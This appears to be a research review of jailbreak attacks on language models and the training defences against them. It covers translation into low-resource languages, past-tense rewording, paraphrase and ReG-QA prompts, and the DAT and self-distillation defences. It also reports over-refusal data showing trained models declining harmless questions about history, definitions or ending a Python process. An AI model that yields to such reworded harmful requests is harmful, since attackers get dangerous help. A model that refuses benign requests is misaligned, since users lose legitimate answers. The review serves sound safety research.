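Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. People then labelled each reply as harmful engagement with the request, a refusal, or unclear. Four of the languages were "low-resource", meaning little text in them is available for training.

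| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

An attacker who could try all four low-resource languages succeeded on 79% of requests. With four high-resource languages, the figure was 11%.

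Refusal rates are more informative about safety training than attack success rates. GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty requests in Hmong, yet it gave harmful answers to fewer than a third of the requests. Most of the remaining replies were nonsense, misread the request or only translated it. GPT-4's poor Hmong prevented more harmful answers than its safety training did, and this effect shrinks as a model gets better at a language.

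These figures call for some caution, because nearly all the apparent successes of the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested were not counted as successes when the replies were judged carefully. Yong and colleagues used human labels and a far more capable model, so their result is much less likely to be an artefact. Still, their label required only that the reply engage with the request, and they found the translated answers less detailed than those from a well-known English role-play jailbreak.

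Refusal carried over well to Italian and Mandarin, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion find it odd that refusal generalizes better across languages than across tenses. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for the past and present tense. They didn't test this by examining a model's internal representations. If they are right, refusal could carry over less well to low-resource languages, because models haven't learned to map them onto the same representations.

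### Questions close to a harmful one

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, looked for varied, natural questions related to a harmful one, rather than altering every request in the same way, as a change of tense or language does. In their method, ReG-QA, a model without safety training first writes 100 answers to the harmful question. GPT-4o then writes ten questions to fit each answer. Neither model is told to evade refusals or given feedback from the target model. For comparison, GPT-4o also paraphrased each original question 1,000 times.

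The first four columns of figures show the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which at least one or at least ten of the 1,000 new questions succeeded. The last two show the average number of successes per 1,000 questions.

| Target | At least 1, ReG-QA | At least 1, paraphrase | At least 10, ReG-QA | At least 10, paraphrase | Average, ReG-QA | Average, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
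| GPT-4o | 89 | 67 | 68 | 38 | 36 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 53 | 50 | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89 | 68 | 68 | 33 | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 123 | 264 |

On GPT-4o, the average ReG-QA question worked less than 4% of the time, so the 89% success rate depends on having 1,000 tries per request. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, about 63% of requests would show at least one success even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Errors at that rate would almost never produce ten successes for the same request, so the "at least 10" columns are more trustworthy.

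The judge assessed each response against the new question, which may be milder than the original. The new questions also contain details from the harmful answers, so a user who didn't already know part of the answer might never ask them. Both concerns apply less to plain paraphrases, and for 38% of requests to GPT-4o, at least ten paraphrases worked. When Addepalli and colleagues sent GPT-4o each original question 100 times, only 3% of the questions ever succeeded.

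The researchers suspect that the newer models were trained on the benchmark's own questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably was not, answered 40% of the original questions within 100 tries, and paraphrases worked on it more often than ReG-QA questions did. If they are right, a low attack success rate on a published benchmark partly reflects how familiar the model is with the benchmark's wording.

### Results on newer models

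OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that past-tense requests were a particular weakness. Both Claude models refused a direct request about promoting racism but gave detailed historical information when asked which tactics had been most effective in the past. A historian could reasonably ask the same question, so it is debatable whether the answer was a failure. However, after allowing for errors by the automatic grader, OpenAI found that Claude did as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario.

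Past-tense rewording also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the older open model SD-XL. A single rewrite succeeded about 34% of the time on average. An adaptive version, which adds historical detail after a refusal, raised the average to 62%, although the paper's abstract gives higher rates, from 67% to 100%. Image services often filter prompts and pictures as well, so these rates don't measure the models' safety training alone.

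Other ordinary framings have had mixed results. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both complied fully on the first turn with a harmful request presented as graduate research, but the study held only five conversations with each model. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) recast harmful requests as multiple-choice questions. On one set of requests, the attack's success rate never exceeded 12% against GPT-5 but exceeded 75% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview in at least one condition. Models of similar age can evidently differ a great deal. These results don't show whether simply changing a request's tense, or translating it into a language such as Zulu, still works on the text models released in 2026.

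### Two ways for adversarial training to fall short

Research on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that training against optimized attacks will fix failures like these. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) found that adversarial training helped with some corruptions, such as noise. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little to natural ones, such as separately collected photographs. Noise resembles an adversarial perturbation because it changes many pixels slightly, while a new collection of photographs can differ in what it shows and how it shows it. A change of tense or language seems more like new photographs than like noise.

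Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. Ideally, adversarial training would reduce the worst-case loss averaged over all harmful prompts and responses in natural language, which they call the population risk, R_pop. Training can fall short of this because the search is too weak to find the worst perturbation, or because the training prompts cover too little of the language. Most research has focused on improving the search. But a model could withstand every small perturbation of 100 present-tense requests and still answer the same requests in the past tense, because the past-tense versions are too far from the originals for those perturbations to reach.

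The two errors correspond to two kinds of prompt. A data-specific prompt is one that would be likely to precede a harmful response in natural text. Models learn from much the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt leads a particular model to respond harmfully, even though a harmful response would be unlikely to follow it in natural text. Hu and colleagues put most GCG and Best-of-N attacks in this group. The boundary isn't sharp, since Huang and colleagues' best suffixes were optimized nonsense but still transferred to several of OpenAI's models.

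### Training on prompts from a diffusion model

To cover a wider range of wordings, Hu and colleagues developed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which starts with harmful responses and generates prompts for them, much as ReG-QA does. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only writing from left to right. The model can therefore take a fixed harmful response and fill in a prompt that might have come before it.

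Hu and colleagues used the diffusion model LLaDA to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. They tested every prompt on the model they wanted to protect and, for each behaviour, kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses. They then ran continuous adversarial training (CAT) on these 1,600 prompts, so that the model also learned to withstand perturbations of the prompts' embeddings.

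They proved a bound on how far the risk on diffusion prompts, R_diff, can be from the risk on natural ones:

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

Here M is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and ε is the average total variation distance between the true distribution of prompts for a response and the diffusion model's distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, the risks can differ by at most 0.2, because the distributions differ in at most a tenth of their probability, and moving that tenth from prompts with a loss of −1 to prompts with a loss of 1 raises the average loss by 0.2.

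The bound gives a reason to expect a better generator to help, but it gives little assurance about any particular wording. Suppose 5% of natural harmful prompts were in the past tense and the diffusion model never produced one. The distance ε could still be as low as 0.05, and a model that failed on every past-tense prompt could satisfy the bound. Nobody can measure ε, because the true distribution is unknown. The theorem also applies to all the prompts the diffusion model would generate, while DAT trains on a selected few.

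### How DAT compares with earlier defences

Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with DAT and with four earlier defences on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The attack columns give the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. The "diffusion" attack tries 1,024 prompts from LLaDA, and "any attack" also includes repeating the plain request 1,000 times. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model answered.

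| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

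The earlier defences reduced GCG's success rate to between 3% and 9%, but diffusion prompts still broke them on 77% to 94% of requests. Even MixAT, which trains on paraphrases as well as perturbations, did little better than the rest. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations stopped most diffusion attacks, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. Only DAT, which trains on diffusion prompts with perturbations, did fairly well against all the attacks.

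But DAT's large lead in the "any attack" column comes almost entirely from the kind of attack it had trained for. Apart from its own stripped-down version, DAT is the only method in the table that trained on diffusion prompts, and the diffusion test uses new requests but the same generator. On the other attacks, DAT was no better overall than CAT, with a lower rate against PAIR, a higher one against GCG and the same one against Best-of-N. Hu and colleagues present past-tense rewording and translation as the failures that motivate their method, but they test neither.

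Two experiments bear on why DAT works. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, instead of the 16 most effective, left the success rate at 61%, even after adjusting for how many safe prompts the model answered. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training prompts must be data-specific. But they selected prompts by how well each worked on one model, so the difference may arise because successful attacks are more useful for training than failed ones.

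### What a model does after it starts to comply

DAT broadens the set of prompts, but it still trains the model towards a prescribed refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, argue that a model also needs to learn to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. They define its recovery probability as

r(x, w) = the probability that the finished response refuses, given prompt x and opening words w

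Qi and colleagues' prefill experiments suggest that r can be nearly 1 with no prefilled opening and much lower after a compliant one. If training never includes a particular opening, the loss does not favour recovering over continuing. The formal version of this argument treats the model's predictions at different points as independent, but in a real network they share weights, so training at one point can still affect another.

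The team gave DAT-trained models the first few words of a compliant answer. On Qwen 2.5 14B, explicit refusals disappeared once the opening reached eight tokens. The model then mostly repeated meaningless tokens or stopped writing, and rarely gave harmful help.

DAT seems to have taught this model a specific refusal sentence more than a general habit of refusing. Out of 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. Compared with the original model, it assigned a higher probability to its own stock refusal but a much lower probability to other ways of refusing. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* found something similar in models trained on one fixed refusal.

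Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) uses the model as its own teacher. A "student" copy receives the attack and writes a response. A frozen "teacher" copy receives the plain request, which it would normally refuse, and computes next-token probabilities at every point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them.

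Suppose the student has written a few compliant words and assigns probability 0.9 to continuing and 0.1 to breaking off, while the teacher assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is about 0.79, and the student can reduce it by becoming more likely to break off. Qi and colleagues' recovery training used fixed harmful openings, whereas ASD uses openings the model currently produces under attack. Only responses that a judge rates harmful count towards this part of the loss. A second part of the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were.

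This can work only if the teacher recovers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved that the student's and the teacher's recovery probabilities differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected total divergence over the rest of the response. If K is 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. The training loss only approximates K, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the student's recovery rate will be close to the teacher's. For Llama 3, the team also told the teacher that the request was harmful and instructed it to refuse.

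| Model | Training | PAIR | Diffusion | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 92% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DAT | 35% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ASD | 3% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DAT, then ASD | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
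| Llama 3 8B | ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

DAT also looked less robust in the new measurements. Hu and colleagues had reported that PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests to the DAT-trained Llama 3 and on none to the DAT-trained Qwen. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version of PAIR, which was also much stronger against the untrained models, succeeded on 38% and 35%.

ASD's training attacks included every kind in the table, so the test shows that ASD generalizes to new requests but gives little evidence about new kinds of attack. The team ran ten rounds of training on Llama 3 and reported the seventh because it had the lowest rate in the "any attack" column. The ninth and tenth had rates of 14% and 16%. Like Hu and colleagues, they did not test a change of tense or language.

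The evidence on recovery is mixed too. On Qwen, ASD refused explicitly more often than DAT after every compliant opening tested. On Llama 3, after an eight-token opening, DAT refused explicitly 16% of the time and ASD 6%, and both gave harmful help 9% of the time. Better recovery may therefore explain some of ASD's advantage on Qwen, but is a less convincing explanation on Llama 3.

### The cost in harmless requests refused

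In Hu and colleagues' test, DAT reduced the share of safe prompts that Llama 3 answered from 66.0% to 46.4%, or 49 more refusals out of 250. The model's MMLU score hardly changed. CAT alone had the same effect on safe prompts, which suggests that the diffusion prompts did not add to the refusals. Circuit breakers look harmless by this measure, but their training data included XSTest, the source of the safe prompts.

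Akhondzadeh and colleagues broke down the refusals on Qwen by type of prompt, with 25 safe prompts of each type.

| Type of safe prompt | No training | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Words with a harmless second meaning | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Safe contexts, such as games | 12% | 88% | 92% |

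After ASD, Qwen often refused prompts that used a word such as "kill" innocently. In one case, it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. Both methods also made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless questions about historical events. If these models resisted past-tense attacks, that could be because they had become more likely to refuse any question about history. A fair test would have to include harmless past-tense questions as well as harmful ones.

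The part of ASD that protects ordinary answers reduces over-refusal. After one round of training without it, Llama 3 answered none of the safe prompts. With it, the model answered 75.6% of them, but attacks also succeeded far more often.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that safety training makes models refuse too much because harmful training examples also contain harmless wording, such as a polite request for help or a mention of making a video, and the model learns to associate all of it with refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed rejected 3.6% of these harmless requests at first. After training on harmful requests and refusals alone, it rejected all of them. When harmless examples made up four-fifths of the training loss, it still rejected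 71%. The share fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to be less like the originals.

If refusal depends this closely on wording, over-refusal and the past-tense failure could have the same cause. The model would refuse harmless requests worded like its harmful training examples and answer harmful requests worded differently.

To reduce over-refusal, Xue and colleagues trained the model on harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones, replacing about 22,000 general instructions with 248 matched examples. The model's refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 1.0% on school maths problems, and from 99.9% to 59.2% on a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful. However, responses without a refusal phrase rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one set of harmful requests. Developers could try the same approach with tense, by pairing each harmful question about the past with a harmless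 one in similar words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead balanced their past-tense refusals with general conversations, which may be partly why over-refusal rose so quickly.
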